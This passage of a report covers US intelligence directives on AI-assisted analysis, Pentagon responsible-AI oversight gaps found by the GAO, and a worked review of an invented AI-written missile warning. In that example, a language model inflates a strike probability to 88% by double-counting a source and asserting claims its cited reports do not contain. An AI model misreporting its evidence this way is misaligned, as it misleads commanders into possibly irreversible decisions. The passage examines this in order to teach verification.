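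In a crisis, an agency may send out an assessment first and add the full sourcing within 30 days. This exception is understandable, but it covers the warnings leaders have to act on soonest.

Under ODNI's newer Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also design AI, where relevant, so that analysts can comply with Directives 203 and 206. According to Federal News Network, a separate December 2024 standard covers citations of public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines* adds that the standard also covers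 generative AI tools.

All three directives appear to remain in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, on an archived website, lists them below a notice that the agencies' policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* does not mark any of them as rescinded.

### Do the rules bind a military analyst with a chatbot?

The answer depends partly on who employs the analyst. The directives apply to intelligence community agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. A combatant command such as Central Command is not one of those agencies. But the 2013 edition of Joint Publication 2-0, the military's intelligence doctrine, extended Directive 203's standards to the commands, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Combatant Command Intelligence Directorate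 Internal Communications Processes* (2018). The Defense Intelligence Agency also supplies most of the civilian analysts at the command intelligence centres that the Inspector General evaluated.

An analyst at a command who writes a finished assessment should follow Directive 203, whether or not a chatbot helped. The other two directives have more gaps. Directive 206 covers only the types of product that agencies have designated, so an individual intelligence report may fall outside it. Doctrine from 2013 predates the 2025 AI directive and so could not have extended it to the commands, though the directive may still apply to an analyst there who is employed by an intelligence agency.

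Whether the ODNI directive applies also depends on the chatbot. ODNI exempts AI that a department provides to its staff, but only if they do not use it for intelligence and it does not run on the intelligence agencies' networks. An intelligence agency's analyst who used GenAI.mil to assess an adversary would therefore still be under the directive. A free public chatbot is exempt from nearly all of the directive, including the duty to tell recipients that AI was used, as long as the analyst uses an unmodified version on the same terms as everyone else and breaks no other rule. This exemption is odd because readers have at least as much reason to want a label on work from a public chatbot.

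A 2015 ODNI rule requires that if an analyst cites a source that no system routinely stores, the agency keep a copy for at least a year. The rule's examples include a transcript of a chat session, presumably meaning a chat between people. If an agency applied the rule to a chatbot, a reviewer could see the exact question the analyst had typed, which is missing from every public account of the Chinese ship.

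Enforcement of Directive 203 is weaker than its text. Intelligence agencies must evaluate samples of their own work against the directive, but the DoD Inspector General (2023) found no formal requirement for combatant commands to run the review boards that do this. Cyber Command had run a board voluntarily, but that board had not met since March 2020.

Some practitioners think the rules themselves need work. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article, warns that such standards can become a bureaucratic performance, and cites the view of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, that analysis is useless if it arrives too late. An analyst can fill a page with citations without asking whether they support the main claim. That is a good reason to have someone open the reports and spot-check the citations rather than drop them.

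### The oversight office

The Pentagon also has its own principles for responsible AI and a small office to promote them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on that office on 14 October 2026. The office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 remained incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, and still had no charter. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization, although the department agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, on staffing and the charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

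The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are in a memo rather than a binding instruction. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

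The office does slow, general work, such as teaching staff what the principles mean and sharing methods between commands. It does not check individual assessments, so a different number of staff would not have stopped a particular false report. Because the office has three people and the military has millions of AI users, most commands will have to work out their own review procedures.

### One warning, reviewed in ten minutes and in six hours

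Suppose a duty officer receives this invented warning at 02:10. A language model has written it from an archive of reports.

> The 12th Missile Regiment has left its garrison and received live warheads. The government has closed a sea area in preparation for a strike on the island airfield within 48 hours. A strike is very likely (88%).

The model cites four reports:

- A commercial satellite image shows the regiment's eight launchers missing from their garrison.
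- An allied intelligence service reports that the regiment has left.
- An intercepted message mentions a delivery of "special items" to Unit 40.
- A public notice closes a sea area to shipping for three days.

The commander can move his aircraft into shelters, which is easy to reverse, or he can strike the launchers first, which is not.

With ten minutes, one officer can do the following:

1. *Minute 1.* Before studying the warning, she writes that the chance of an attack this week was about 1% yesterday.
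2. *Minutes 2–3.* She splits the text into claims and marks the ones a strike would depend on: the live warheads, the purpose of the closure and the 48 hours.
3. *Minutes 4–6.* She opens the reports behind those claims. The intercept does not mention warheads or the 12th Regiment. The notice gives no reason for the closure, and "48 hours" appears nowhere.
4. *Minutes 7–8.* She opens the allied report and finds that it relies on the same satellite image.
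5. *Minute 9.* She searches for exercises by the regiment and finds none, but cannot tell whether the archive would contain them.
6. *Minute 10.* She rewrites the warning and lists what she has not checked.

The model's 88% follows if the image and the allied report each have a likelihood ratio of 5, the intercept 10 and the closure 3. Their product is 750, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into 750 to 99. The officer counts the image once and sets the intercept's ratio to 1 until someone identifies Unit 40. The product is then 5 × 3 = 15, which gives odds of 15 to 99, or 13%. She writes: "The 12th Regiment's launchers have left their garrison, according to one image. The government has closed a sea area for reasons we do not know. An attack this week is very unlikely (5–20%), but much more likely than yesterday." This probability is high enough to justify sheltering the aircraft but far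 too low to justify a strike.

With six hours, three people can go further.

| Time | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:45 | Two analysts read the four reports separately, without the AI's text, and record their estimates | 10% and 20% |
| 0:45–2:30 | One asks the signals staff about Unit 40 | It is a depot that stores target drones |
| 0:45–2:30 | The other searches past sea closures without using the first model's results | The government has closed the same area every spring for five years |
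| 2:30–3:30 | A model from another company argues for an exercise, and the third person opens every report it cites | One new report: the regiment booked a test range last month |
| 3:30–5:00 | They ask for a new satellite image | Six launchers stand in the open at the range, and two are missing |
| 5:00–6:00 | They compare estimates and write the assessment, with any dissent on the first page | 1%, with one dissent |

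The closure now has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because it happens every spring. Launchers lined up in the open are perhaps a quarter as likely before an attack as at other times, because a commander planning an attack would want to hide them. The odds of an attack become 5 × ¼ to 99, a probability of about 1%. The booking adds little once the image shows the launchers at the range. One analyst still puts the chance at 5% because two launchers are missing, and the commander reads her reason in the second paragraph. He can ask for another image before bringing his aircraft out again.

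Both reviews take time, and either can dismiss a real warning. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* notes that AI can produce correlations in seconds, while checking sources and coordinating between agencies can take hours or days. No public study gives the error rates of these reviews, so the following figures are invented. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 10 precede a real attack. The short review removes 60% of the false warnings and dismisses 5% of the real ones. The long review removes 90% of the false warnings and dismisses 2% of the real ones, but 3 of the 10 attacks begin before it ends.

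| | No review | Ten minutes | Six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warnings that reach the commander | 990 | 396 | 99 |
| Real attacks without a warning in time | 0 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Staff hours for 1,000 warnings | 0 | 167 | 18,000 |

The short review spares the commander about 1,200 false warnings for every attack it misses, so it is worth having unless missing an attack is more than about 1,200 times as harmful as acting on a false warning. For the long review alone, the threshold falls to about 280 times, mainly because some attacks arrive during the six hours it takes. A commander might shelter aircraft without any review because doing so by mistake does little harm, but striking another country's missiles by mistake could start a war.

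The commander can therefore order minor precautions after ten minutes and let the longer review continue before considering anything he cannot undo. For missiles already in flight, even ten minutes may be too long, so he has to rely mostly on independent sensors to check the warning. Even a warning that survives six hours of review would probably be false. With these figures, 99 false warnings and about 7 real ones would survive, so a commander who struck first on each of them would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.
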